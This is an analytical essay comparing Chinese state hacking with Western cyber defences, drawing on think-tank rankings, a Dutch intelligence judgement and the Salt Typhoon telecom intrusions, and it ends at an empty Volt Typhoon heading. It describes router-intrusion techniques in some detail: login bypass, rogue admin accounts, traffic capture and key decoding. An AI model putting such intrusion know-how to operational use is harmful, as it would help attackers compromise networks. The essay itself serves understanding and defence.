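# Chinese State Hacking and Western Cyber Defences: Which Is Ahead, and What It Means for AI Laboratories

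## Three comparisons and the problem of unseen intrusions

In state hacking, a government's employees, or companies it pays, enter computer networks without the owner's permission. Most of it is espionage, in which the intruders read or copy what they find, and some is preparation for sabotage. Many states do this. According to MeriTalk's summary of their 2025 threat assessment, American intelligence agencies call China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks.

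A common claim is that China attacks well but defends its own networks badly, and that Western states defend better. Another is that Chinese state hackers are now ahead of Western defences, meaning the protection of government, company and infrastructure networks in the United States and allied countries. Companies that build advanced AI have a direct interest in whether either claim is true, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model.

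Both claims run together things that need separating. Offensive capability is the ability to enter, stay in, steal from or disrupt another party's networks. Cyber defence is the ability to prevent, detect, remove and recover from intrusions. A country can have a lot of one and little of the other, so there are three comparisons to make:

- Chinese offence against Western defence: do Chinese state hackers get into Western networks, and can they stay there?
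- Chinese defence against Western defence: whose networks would the same attacker find harder to enter?
- Chinese offence against American offence: which country's hackers are better at the job?

Settling one of these comparisons does little to settle the others. Suppose that American hackers are the best in the world and Chinese hackers a close second. The Chinese hackers may still get into most of the American networks they try, because they have to get past a telephone company's router, not America's own hackers. Western networks could also be easy for Chinese hackers to enter yet better protected than networks in China.

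*On the Asymmetric Advantages of Cyberwarfare*, a study written for the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, describes a long-running scholarly dispute over whether hacking favours weak or strong states. Some scholars think it favours the weak, because it is cheap to start and rich, heavily networked countries offer more to attack. Others answer that serious operations take a great deal of money and time (their example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges) and that strong states can also spend more on defence. Both views can be partly right about the United States, which is rich enough to employ excellent hackers but depends on networks so heavily that its opponents have a very large number of targets.

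The evidence divides along the same lines. When Chinese hackers break into an American telephone company, we learn about Chinese offence against Western defence, but not how well a Chinese telephone company would have resisted the same hackers. A leak of Chinese police files is evidence of poor protection in one Chinese office, but we would have to look at Western leaks too before concluding that China defends worse than the West. American break-ins in China reflect both American offence and Chinese defence, and the two are hard to separate. To compare Chinese and American offence properly, we would need records of how both countries' hackers did against the same networks.

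Headcounts are less conclusive than they seem. In January 2024 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if those staff worked on nothing but China. That compares all of China's hackers with part of one American agency, and leaves out the US military, intelligence services and security industry. Lin (2026), in *Taking a Bigger Byte*, his testimony to a US congressional commission as chief executive of Twenty Technologies, quotes the remark but puts little weight on the exact ratio. He takes it as a sign that China can run many campaigns at once, which seems a fair reading.

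### Who attacks and who defends

Chinese state actors are mainly hackers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the private contractors who work for them. According to Lin, the MSS, a civilian intelligence service, often aims for long, covert access to foreign networks, while the PLA collects what it would need for a war. Lin also includes the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police and hacks more for domestic control and to pursue critics abroad. The contractors are harder to classify because some hack both on orders and on their own initiative, then sell the results to several state customers.

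On 19 April 2024, the PLA broke up its Strategic Support Force and moved its hackers into a new Cyberspace Force, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the top body of the Chinese armed forces. The older force had lasted less than nine years, according to *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *The Cyberspace Force*, Costello (2025) pieced together the new force's structure from recruitment notices, procurement documents and similar open sources. Five regional bases, roughly one for each military theatre, gather technical intelligence. A separate Cyberspace Operations Base houses the offensive units and researchers who look for software flaws and build tools.

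Before the reforms, which began in 2016, each part of the PLA found vulnerabilities and built tools on its own, and PLA hackers had a reputation for smash-and-grab theft and moonlighting. Costello thinks central control is a likely cause of the more disciplined operations since then. But Xi Jinping and Barack Obama also agreed in 2015 to restrain some kinds of hacking, so it is difficult to say how much of the change came from the reforms.

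Chinese rules give the state another advantage. Companies and researchers in China must report the software flaws they find to the government before telling the public, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022).

On the American side, the National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign networks and publishes defensive advice. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian government bodies and infrastructure operators protect themselves. The two agencies issue joint warnings with the FBI and foreign partners, including one in August 2025 about Chinese intrusions into telecommunications and other networks. Private companies, not these agencies, defend their own networks day to day, usually with software and investigators from security firms such as Palo Alto Networks or Google's subsidiary Mandiant.

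Most public knowledge of state hacking also comes from these firms. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of the industry's reporting, gathered 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Commercial firms wrote 629 of them, and independent research centres wrote the other 71.

### Intrusions that nobody sees, and intrusions that nobody publishes

An intrusion can enter the public record only if somebody discovers it. Any count of known cases therefore depends on the detection rate, the share of actual intrusions that the defender discovers, and almost nobody knows that rate. Dutch military intelligence believes that only a fraction of Chinese operations against Dutch interests come to light, according to The Record's article *China's cyber capabilities now equal to the US, warns Dutch intelligence*.

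As a hypothetical example, suppose Western defenders discover 40 Chinese intrusions in a year, and that this is 40% of the real total of 100. Suppose Chinese defenders discover 10 American intrusions, but that this is only 5% of the real total of 200. Someone who compares the raw counts will conclude that Chinese hackers are four times as active as American ones, when they are half as active.

Different publication rates widen the gap. If Western victims and firms publish half of the intrusions they discover, and Chinese victims and firms publish a tenth, the public sees 20 intrusions by China and one by the United States.

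| Invented figures | Chinese intrusions into Western networks | American intrusions into Chinese networks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual intrusions | 100 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 40% | 5% |
| Discovered | 40 | 10 |
| Share of discoveries that become public | 50% | 10% |
| Public | 20 | 1 |

The result depends on the 5% Chinese detection rate. At 10% the two real totals would be equal, and at any higher rate Chinese hackers would have carried out more intrusions. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, because a 5% rate could mean that Chinese defenders are poor or that American hackers hide well. Changes in the number of known cases can also mislead. If Western defenders improved from detecting 40% to 60% of the same 100 intrusions, known cases would rise from 40 to 60, which would look like a surge in Chinese hacking.

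The publication shares in the table are made up, but there is evidence for the direction of the gap. SentinelOne, an American security firm, found that until the summer of 2021 the most prominent Chinese security firms had never independently attributed a break-in inside China to a group linked to the United States. They also did not release the technical data that firms elsewhere treat as a minimum. SentinelOne puts this down to policy rather than lack of skill. It says Chinese firms had probably been writing such reports since at least 2016 but withholding them, most likely because of state secrecy laws. SentinelOne is not a neutral judge of Chinese firms, and one of them, Antiy, responded with its own paper, *Fight Against the Bald Eagle in the Fog*.

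China has since accused the United States of hacking much more often. SentinelOne found that the state newspaper *Global Times* linked the NSA to hacking 24 times in 2022 and never in 2021. This increase does not show that American hacking grew. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) treats the new accusations as counter-narratives meant to shield China's own hackers.

Western reporting is far broader than Chinese reporting, but it too under-reports American operations. Yoffe, Matania and Sommer (2025), in *The rise of responsible behavior*, studied Western firms' reports on Western hackers from 2010 to 2022 and found that the reports became fewer and less detailed as geopolitical considerations weighed more heavily in the firms' decisions.

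Western reports also sometimes leave out China. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks exposed a global espionage campaign without naming a country, although a draft had connected the hackers to Beijing. Two people familiar with the matter said the company feared retaliation against itself or its clients (Claims Journal, 2026). Attribution, the judgement about who carried out an intrusion and how confident the investigators are, may also be getting harder. Analysts often group intrusions that share code and habits. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects this to become much more difficult if other groups follow a Chinese one that has used AI to enlarge its stock of malware.

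Commercial as well as political considerations influence which intrusions are reported publicly. *A tale of two cybers* describes public reports as marketing for paid services, so firms favour cases with a prominent victim and an unusual technique. The reports mostly leave out victims who cannot pay for protection, such as activist groups. The published record probably overstates how often state hackers use new techniques, and it contains little about ordinary break-ins at poor organisations.

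### What a single case can show

Because these counts are so unreliable, the details of individual cases matter more. Five are worth checking in each case: how the intruder got in, whether a fix for the flaw existed, how long the intruder stayed, who discovered the intrusion, and whether the defender removed the intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives typical values for several of these from Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Its figures cover clients around the world and all kinds of attackers, including criminals, so they are useful background for a Chinese case but would be misleading as a measure of Chinese hacking or Western defences.

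A simple entry method does not prove that an attacker has limited skills, since hackers have little reason to use a rare technique where a common one will work. Exploiting a software flaw was the most common way in, at 32% of Mandiant's cases, compared with 11% for fraudulent telephone calls. Espionage groups often target edge devices, the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that sit between a private network and the internet, because these usually cannot run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers.

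The method sometimes also reveals how the groups are organised. In early 2021, at least five Chinese groups used the same flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server, and the exploit code had spread among Chinese groups before Microsoft released a fix. Vanderlee (2022), testifying for Mandiant, suggested this might indicate shared development and perhaps a central coordinator.

Credit and blame for an intrusion depend partly on whether a fix existed. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix for it, so the victim could not have patched in time, though it might still have noticed the intruder afterwards. A known vulnerability is a published flaw with a fix that some owners have not yet applied, so an intrusion through one is at least partly the defender's fault. Kutscher estimates that exploitation began on average seven days *before* the patch came out, though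 a few flaws exploited in secret for a long time can make this mean earlier.

Lin argues that using known flaws quickly and at scale, and turning them into durable access, is a mature capability in itself. He therefore objects to analysts ranking attackers by their zero-days. His argument is persuasive for a campaign across many networks, but weaker for a single break-in through an old flaw, which mostly shows that the victim was slow to fix it.

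Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The median across Mandiant's cases was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and for espionage it was 122 days. These figures leave out the most successful intrusions, which were never found, so the true figure for espionage is probably higher. The median can also rise when defence improves, because a more thorough search can turn up several old intrusions. The starting date is often a guess, too. Intruders using malware called BRICKSTORM stayed in some networks for nearly 400 days, and owners who kept their logs for the standard 90 days could not see how the intrusion began.

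Mandiant reports that victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, learned of it from an outside party in 34%, and were notified by the attacker in 14%. The last group comes largely from ransomware, where criminals announce themselves in order to be paid. Spies do not, so the overall split cannot be applied to espionage. Who discovered a particular intrusion is still informative. A victim that finds the intruder itself has a working defence, while detection by a supplier or government agency counts towards the country's defence but not the victim's.

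Removal is the hardest of the five to verify. Kutscher reports that BRICKSTORM on network devices routinely survives standard clean-up and restarts, and the devices store so little that investigators find few traces. A company that announces an intruder has gone often knows only that it has stopped finding signs of one.

Attack and defence are both uneven within a country, so none of this describes a country as a whole. One ministry or company can have excellent protection while another has hardly any. Among the Chinese groups that exploited Exchange in 2021, three seemed to choose their targets with care while others scanned widely and compromised tens of thousands of servers. Lin explains such differences by mission more than by competence, since some groups need to stay hidden and others can risk being caught. Colin Ferris of the security firm Silverfort, speaking to Infosecurity Magazine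 about Chinese hackers' use of AI, said that what researchers observe in one operation should be kept separate from assumptions about what the Chinese state can do in general. For AI companies too, a national average matters less than the protection around one developer's weights, for which the research organisation RAND has a separate five-step scale.

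## The 2021 IISS ranking and the 2026 Dutch intelligence judgement

Two expert comparisons of Chinese and American cyber capabilities seem to conflict. In June 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, which ranked the United States alone at the top. The institute expected China to need at least ten years to catch up. In April 2026 the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, wrote in its annual report, *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025*, that China was probably already level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

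### What the IISS concluded

The IISS researchers began work in February 2019 and studied 15 states. Four belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) and three are allies of it (France, Israel and Japan). Four more are countries that those allies regard as threats (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), and India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam were at an earlier stage of development. The researchers assessed each state in seven categories:

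- strategy and doctrine
- governance, command and control
- core cyber-intelligence capability
- cyber empowerment and dependence, roughly how far a country uses digital technology and whose technology it is
- cyber security and resilience
- global leadership in cyberspace affairs
- offensive cyber capability

Only one of the seven categories covers defence, and one covers offence. The IISS describes its method as "principally qualitative", so a country's tier is an expert judgement rather than a calculated score. The first tier is for states with world-leading strengths in every category, and only the United States qualified. China is in the second tier, for states with world-leading strengths in some categories, along with Russia, Britain, Australia, Canada, France and Israel. The other seven countries are in the third.

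These definitions make the tiers coarse. A country would be in the second tier if it had superb hackers and poor defences, or superb defences and hardly any hackers. China and Australia share a tier, but that doesn't mean they are equally dangerous attackers.

The written judgements are more useful. According to Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021), the researchers concluded that China's "core cyber defenses remain weak compared with those of the United States" and that its policies for making critical infrastructure resilient were at an early stage. They were more careful about offence, judging that American capability was "probably" more developed than any other country's but that its full potential was largely undemonstrated.

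According to TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*, the IISS also thought that the United States had done more than any other country to defend its critical infrastructure, but still had major weak points. "Weak" therefore means weak compared with the United States.

South China Morning Post's *US remains the world’s dominant power in cyberspace* reports two of the researchers' reasons for marking China down: it still depended on foreign companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm for core internet technology, and it needed to "radically improve" its teaching of cyber security and related subjects. Free Malaysia Today's *China’s cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021), a reprint of a *Financial Times* article, adds that Beijing concentrated on "content security", meaning the removal of politically subversive material, and that this may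 have drawn attention away from the security of the networks that carry it. The researchers also thought that ideology and the Communist Party's political goals distorted China's analysis of the intelligence it collected. This last reason concerns how well China uses what its hackers steal and has little to do with defence.

China's dependence on foreign technology is not clearly a weakness in itself, because Western organisations run the same Microsoft products and Chinese hackers have broken into those organisations through the same flaws. The disadvantage is that China does not control the software. The companies that write and repair it are subject to American law, and American agencies may know more about its flaws.

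The "ten years" was a forecast that China would be unable to match American capabilities for at least a decade, not a measurement of how far behind China was in 2021. A country three years behind might need ten years to catch up if the leader keeps improving. Greg Austin, the IISS senior fellow who explained the findings to the press, told the South China Morning Post that the main reason for American superiority was the relative standing of the two digital economies. The estimate seems to have been based more on industrial strength than on any record of how Chinese hackers or network defenders had performed.

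### Austin's case that China defends badly

Austin had argued the point about defence at greater length in an article a year earlier. He was also part of the IISS team, so the article and the ranking should not count as independent opinions.

*The Strategic Implications of China's Weak Cyber Defences* (Austin, 2020) relies heavily on financial and staffing figures. Chinese firms devoted 1.78% of their investment to cyber security, compared with 4.78% for American firms and 3.75% in the rest of the world. China's whole security industry was worth about $6 billion in 2018, when IBM's security business alone may have earned $4 billion. One Chinese company put the supply of trained staff at about 100,000 and expected demand to reach 1.4 million in 2020. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, placed China 27th in its security index, behind Croatia and Egypt.

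The armed forces draw on the same pool of people. The PLA's Information Engineering University raised its yearly undergraduate places in cyber subjects from 326 in 2013 to 737 in 2019. Austin thinks this may still be too few, but the increase shows that the military had noticed the problem and was acting on it.

He dates that realisation to 2013. In June of that year Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the NSA, disclosed that the agency had been inside Chinese networks for years. A few months earlier Mandiant had exposed a secret PLA hacking unit, and Austin writes that the company "was able to penetrate" it. But he adds in a footnote that FireEye, which owned Mandiant, later said investigators had only used monitoring to which third parties had consented. The exposure embarrassed the PLA either way, but it is weaker evidence about the unit's defences than the main text suggests.

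Most of Austin's evidence measures inputs to defence, such as budgets and degree courses. These presumably matter, but they do not measure how often a capable attacker gets in. Some of his sources also have something to gain. Tencent, whose researchers supplied the investment figures, sells security services. The incident data he cites are mixed. Phishing cases in China fell by 72.5% from 2016 to 2017, while tampering with government web pages rose by 30%.

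In *China’s cyber defence weakness*, a shorter version of the argument published by The China Story, he writes that there is no strong consensus on how to measure cyber security, so analysts must rely on proxies such as notable breaches, surveys and the opinions of leading figures. He suspects that the UN agency's index rates China too highly because it partly reflects discussions with Chinese officials. His evidence as a whole makes it likely that Chinese defences were weak around 2019, but it does not show how weak.

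He is mainly interested in what this would mean in a war with the United States. He expects American forces to try to use Chinese networks to cause confusion and paralysis, disable weapons and communications, and cut commanders off from their units. He listed ten targets that Chinese planners probably fear for, beginning with the command systems for strategic nuclear missiles and including the electric grids around naval and air bases. He argues that if those planners cannot count on their networks surviving, they will want any fighting to be short and contained. He expects them to put off using force against Taiwan for as long as possible, and to prefer subversion and political pressure to large cyber attacks on American forces.

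By July 2023 he was going further, saying in a webinar published as UTS:ACRI's *Cyber impacts on the US/PRC military balance* (2023) that the advantage of the United States and its allies was so clear that it deterred China from deciding on a large-scale war over Taiwan. He reasoned that analysts should compare one side's cyber offence with the other side's cyber defence, just as they should compare one side's ships with the other's anti-ship missiles.

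He was right to compare offence with defence, but he set American offence against Chinese defence and said little about the reverse, even though he granted that Chinese espionage had been impressive. His other main example was Ukraine, which had withstood Russian cyber attacks with American help. This is good evidence about Russia but much weaker evidence about China. The claim about deterrence is also nearly untestable, since China has many other reasons not to start a war over Taiwan.

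### Two replies to the IISS

Nick Beecroft responded to the IISS within days in *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities* (2021), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He argued that a ranking at one moment is misleading for a country with a long-term programme, because many Chinese operations collect data or secure access that may only become useful years later. In 2015, for instance, hackers stole sensitive data on millions of people connected to the US government, and the intelligence value of such a theft does not show up in the year it happens. He added that a state must not only possess a capability but also use it in a way whose benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

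This is a good objection to an overall ranking and to the reassuring headlines that followed it. It weakens the claim about defence much less, and Beecroft hardly discusses that claim. China's long-term strategy does not make a ministry's network any harder to enter today. Beecroft also concludes that the effects of Chinese cyber power would only emerge over at least the next decade, a claim that is difficult to disprove before 2031.

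Robert Hannigan, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told the *Financial Times* that he agreed with many of the IISS's conclusions but questioned how much weak defences would hold China and Russia back. He argued that criminal groups tolerated by Russia were besieging Western economies, and that China and Russia needed good security less urgently because they faced nothing similar from the West.

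Hannigan is probably right about ordinary crime, but a low level of crime does not protect Chinese networks from the NSA. It could even make them more vulnerable, because frequent attacks force organisations to fix flaws that might otherwise go unnoticed for years.

### Why other rankings put China elsewhere

China's position has varied a great deal from one ranking to another:

| | EIU–Booz Allen | Belfer 2020 | IISS 2021 | Belfer 2022 |
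|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | top three | 1st | first tier | 1st |
| China | 13th | 2nd | second tier | 2nd |
| Britain | top three | 3rd | second tier | 4th |
| Russia | below 13th | 4th | second tier | 3rd |
| Australia | top three | 10th | second tier | 5th |

The oldest of these is an index by the Economist Intelligence Unit and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. It ranked China behind Argentina, Mexico and Brazil. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations compared this ranking with the almost weekly press reports of Chinese espionage. In *Is China a Paper Tiger in Cyberspace?*, he called the index and a similar one from Brussels very subjective because they depended on interviews, surveys and vague metrics.

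Segal did not dismiss the result, however. Chinese military writers at the time were describing their country as vulnerable and its management of cyber security as fragmented. He considered whether this was deception or a message to domestic audiences, but thought the simplest explanation was that Chinese policymakers really feared China was near the bottom.

Harvard's Belfer Center took another approach in its 2020 index, which covered 30 countries and seven national objectives, using public data for 32 indicators of intent and 27 of capability. Schneier (2020), in *Ranking National Cyber Power*, welcomed the attempt but thought people should debate the criteria. Counting intent favours states with large ambitions, and China has declared many.

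The 2020 index and the IISS seem to disagree outright about China's cyber defences. The Harvard researchers found that China had closed the gap on the United States in cyber defence, surveillance and building up its commercial cyber sector, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber power is neck-and-neck with US, Harvard research finds*. Less than a year later, the IISS called China's core defences weak. The two assessments probably differ partly because new strategies and laws count for a lot in an index built on intent and public data, whereas the IISS researchers asked whether the policies had matured. The IISS's approach seems more accurate for judging whether an attacker could get in, though neither group tested any networks.

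For 2022 the Harvard team cut the number of indicators to 29 and used eight objectives. The indicators included data protection laws, technical standards, research and attributed cyber attacks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The World’s 30 Cyber Superpowers* (2023). Voo, Hemani and Cassidy (2022) present the index, in *National Cyber Power Index 2022*, as a measure of demonstrated capability and intent. China stayed second. MeriTalk's *US Ranks Number 1 in New Cyber Power Report* lists Vietnam eighth and Iran tenth, although the IISS had put both in its bottom tier a year earlier.

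The use of attributed attacks may account for some of this, since a state can gain points by getting caught.

Changing the weights given to offence and defence can reverse a ranking even when the scores stay the same. Suppose country A scores 9 out of 10 for offence and 3 for defence, while country B scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, B leads by 6.5 to 6. If offence counts double, A leads by 7 to 6. The separate defence scores are a better guide to defence than either total. An overall rank is therefore poor evidence for or against either claim about China, and second place in the Harvard ranking does not refute a low mark for defence from the IISS.

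### What the Dutch service wrote

The MIVD's judgement is narrower than any of these rankings. The MIVD says the PLA's 2024 reorganisation allowed Chinese hackers to keep adapting their tools and infrastructure during 2025 and to respond very flexibly to opportunities. It estimates that China can now combine offensive cyber capabilities with military operations better than before. It concludes that China is now "probably" (*waarschijnlijk*) on an equal footing with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities.

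The annual report contains two separate statements about defence. The first is a finding by "the services", evidently the MIVD and its civilian counterpart the AIVD, that detection, response and mitigation are often not equal to the large and professional Chinese threat. They cite Chinese hackers' use of zero-days and how quickly the hackers turn newly published flaws into working attacks. Several parts of one PLA unit competed to find flaws in the same type of edge device. The finding concerns the Netherlands and its allies, and the word "often" is an important qualification.

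The second statement is an estimate about the Netherlands alone. The MIVD believes that defenders probably detect and then mitigate a limited part of Chinese cyber operations against Dutch interests. This part includes only operations that are both detected and mitigated, so the estimate does not imply that nearly all Chinese operations go undetected. It would still be true if defenders detected half of all operations but mitigated only a fifth.

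The MIVD gives no percentage and does not explain how it arrived at the estimate. An intelligence agency can learn about operations that the victims missed, for example by watching the servers that hackers use, but it cannot count the operations that it has missed itself. The MIVD also has an interest in the subject, since its director uses the foreword to the same annual report to call for a revision of the 2017 law that sets the powers of the Dutch services. The estimate may still be right, and the MIVD is in a better position to make it than most, but it is an informed impression of scale and cannot be used as a detection rate.

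The parity judgement is less well supported on the American side. A Dutch service that investigates Chinese operations against Dutch and allied targets has good evidence about Chinese hackers. It is unclear how much the service knows about the best American tools, and as an ally it would be unlikely to publish what it knows. The IISS had already pointed out that American offensive capability was largely undemonstrated. If the United States has substantial capabilities it has not used, the parity judgement could overstate China's relative strength.

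American intelligence agencies have described China in different terms, singling it out in their 2025 assessment as the most active and persistent cyber threat. The ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) announced the next edition on 18 March. That edition describes both China and Russia as the most persistent cyber adversaries, according to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site for US government executives. Persistence is about how often and how stubbornly hackers try. A country could lead on that measure with only average skill, so the American wording neither confirms nor contradicts the Dutch view that China has reached parity. A review in The National Interest (2026) gave the 2026 assessment a strong grade for its analysis of the cyber landscape but complained that it hedged on specific operations then under way.

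### How far the two judgements conflict

The IISS found China's defences weaker than America's, while the MIVD found that Dutch and allied defences against Chinese hackers were often inadequate. These findings hardly conflict, because even the best defender in the world may regularly lose to a strong attacker.

The two assessments do differ on offence. In 2021 the IISS thought the United States was probably ahead, and in 2026 the MIVD thought China was probably level. Both judgements are hedged, and five years and a reorganisation of the PLA's hackers separate them, so China may simply have caught up. Whether that contradicts the IISS's forecast depends on what its ten years covered. TelecomTV took them to cover both defence and offence, in which case China would have closed the offensive gap in half the time. On Austin's explanation, they concerned the digital economy more, and the MIVD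 offers no view on that.

The evidence that China's defences are weak most needs updating. The MIVD's chapter on China does not rate them, and an American threat assessment is designed to cover dangers to the United States. A September 2025 study on The Republic of Agora (2025) still cited the IISS on possible flaws in China's cyber ecosystem. The case that China defends badly therefore relies on data from about 2018 to 2021, and Beijing has tightened its cyber-security laws since then. American offence has presumably improved as well, so even if Chinese networks are now better defended, they might not be harder for the NSA to enter.

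## Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon: long-term access to telephone and utility networks

Two long campaigns against American networks help test the MIVD's view that allied defenders are often no match for Chinese hackers. Microsoft named the groups behind them Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon. Salt Typhoon spied on telephone and internet companies, partly to learn what American officials were saying and to whom. Volt Typhoon got into utilities and transport companies, and American agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict.

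### What Salt Typhoon took

American officials disclosed the telephone intrusions in late 2024. By July 2025 they had counted at least nine affected American providers and several more abroad, according to Defense One (2025). CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* names Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen among the targets. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) also lists Viasat, Charter and Windstream.

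The totals for organisations of all kinds are much higher and less consistent. it-daily's *Fast and Effective* cites an FBI figure of at least 200 American companies, while Cybersecurity Italia's *Salt Typhoon, rischi per le Telco globali e competizione cyber* cites FBI officials for at least 200 companies worldwide. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that the FBI has also mentioned more than 80 countries. None of these totals separates companies whose routers the hackers briefly used from companies whose customers they spied on for months.

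The hackers copied tens of millions of call records, which show who called whom and when, but not what anyone said. They also obtained text messages and the audio of some senior officials' calls. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, was among their targets, according to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026).

Defense One reports that Salt Typhoon reached the wiretap systems of some American telephone companies. The law requires these companies to keep equipment that lets police listen to a suspect's calls under a court order. Anyone who could read the wiretap requests would learn which phones American investigators were monitoring, perhaps including those of China's own agents. Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) reports that, according to AT&T, the hackers had been trying to get information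 about foreign intelligence, which is consistent with an interest in those requests.

Besides telephone companies, Salt Typhoon got into state National Guard networks. ITPro reports that it stayed there for almost a year and may have seen sensitive military and police information. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the same hackers had got into the email system used by staff of several House committees, though it was unclear whether they had read any messages. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations "unfounded speculation and accusations", according to TechRadar's *Congressional staff emails hacked as part of Salt Typhoon campaign*.

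The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from twelve other countries also signed. The agencies trace the activity to at least 2021 and link it to three Chinese companies that sell cyber services to the PLA and the MSS. They avoid the name Salt Typhoon because the activity only partly overlaps with what security firms call by that name. Some incidents that the press attributes to Salt Typhoon may therefore be the work of other hackers.

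According to the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, Salt Typhoon got into the routers of smaller hosting providers in the Netherlands, companies that rent out servers and web space. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the hackers break into edge devices such as routers regardless of who owns them, because a device at a company that doesn't interest them can be a route into one that does. The Dutch intelligence services said in August 2025 that, as far as they knew, the hackers had gone no further than the routers.

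### How the hackers got in and stayed

As of August 2025, the agencies had not seen these hackers use any zero-days. The hackers were having "considerable success" with published flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The agencies list five flaws for owners to fix first, three in Cisco's router software and one each in products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. The oldest is a Cisco flaw from 2018, which router owners had about three years to fix before the earliest operations in the advisory.

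According to the advisory, the hackers attacked large numbers of internet-facing routers at once. On some Cisco models, they used one flaw to bypass the login page and create an administrator account, then a second to run any command. They changed the router's access list, which controls whose traffic it accepts, so they could get back in. They also opened extra remote-access services on unusual port numbers, which monitoring software was less likely to check.

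The hackers then collected passwords. Administrators of large networks often log in to their routers through a central server, and the hackers used the router's own recording function to copy that login traffic. The traffic is encrypted with a shared key, but at least one router stored its key in an encoding that anyone can reverse. With the key, the hackers could decrypt the recordings elsewhere and then log in to other routers with administrators' real passwords. Sometimes the username and password were both "cisco", so the hackers could log in without intercepting any traffic.

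From inside the routers, the hackers could copy customers' traffic, and they also sought subscriber records, network diagrams and lists of suppliers. They sent data out through encrypted tunnels and over the direct links between carriers, where a large transfer attracts little attention.

So far this looks more like poor maintenance than superior hacking. Patching, better passwords and safer settings would have closed most of the routes the agencies describe. However, the agencies call the hackers' ways in "a critical information gap", meaning that for many victims they do not know how the intrusion began. Investigators have observed no zero-days, but they may have missed some, because the hackers deleted logs or switched logging off, and a zero-day is especially hard to reconstruct without logs. TechRadar lists zero-days among the group's usual techniques but gives no example. The agencies'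 account deserves more weight because it draws on investigations in several countries.

Staying hidden took more skill than getting in, and it required a lot of patience and close knowledge of carriers' equipment. The hackers kept their tools in a small Linux system that some Cisco routers can run and few owners monitor closely. They made their commands appear in the logs to come from inside the network. They also broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

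The hackers also made mistakes. They reused file names such as "mycap" for their recordings and favoured recognisable patterns of port numbers, which the agencies could publish as things to search for. They also ran a command that only restored a default setting, and the agencies say they do not know why. The hackers seem to have been experienced specialists following a routine, which was good enough for the networks they were in.

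### Who found the hackers, and whether they have gone

T-Mobile's engineers discovered the intrusion themselves when they noticed someone running commands on the company's routers that seemed to probe the structure of the network. Jeff Simon, the company's security chief, told Bloomberg in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2024) that the behaviour was not "inherently malicious" but was unusual enough to investigate. He said the engineers removed the intruders before they reached any customer data. In *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies*, Simon contrasted this with reports that hackers had been reading other providers' customer data for a long time.

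The intruders had reached T-Mobile through a router belonging to another telecommunications company, it-daily reports. Simon and three colleagues drove to a data centre in Washington state and cut the affected system's external cable with scissors. The cable now hangs in a frame at T-Mobile's headquarters, so the story is partly publicity. The comparison is still useful because the same hackers had much more success against other telecommunications companies at about the same time. T-Mobile may have been lucky to look so early, but its experience suggests that at least some other telephone companies could have done better.

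The wider discovery reflects well on American defence as a whole but not on the carriers, because the government seems to have played a larger part in it. Jen Easterly, CISA's director until January 2025, said the agency's staff had detected the same hackers on federal networks before anyone connected them with the telephone companies.

AT&T announced in December 2024 that its networks were clear of the hackers. It may have been right, but the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published eight months later gives reasons for caution. The hackers usually keep several ways into a network, and closing one can alert them to protect the rest. The agencies therefore recommend finding every way in before closing them all at once. A clean-up at one company can also prompt the hackers to hide better at others. Cybersecurity Italia reports that the FBI advised Americans to use end-to-end encrypted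 messaging apps, which protect the content of messages even if someone is inside the carrier's network.

A congressional committee has since identified another possible weakness. American regulators denied or revoked the licences of three Chinese state carriers between 2019 and 2022, but never ordered them to remove their equipment or private network links, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*. In routing data from the days when the campaign became public, the committee found China Mobile's international network at least 192 times in routes to the hackers' servers. The committee does not allege that the carrier's American staff knew of the campaign, and it says the routing evidence is not definitive. The findings are good evidence of a gap in the licensing orders, but the routing data is weak evidence of how the hacking worked because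 traffic routinely crosses large carriers' networks for ordinary reasons.

### Volt Typhoon

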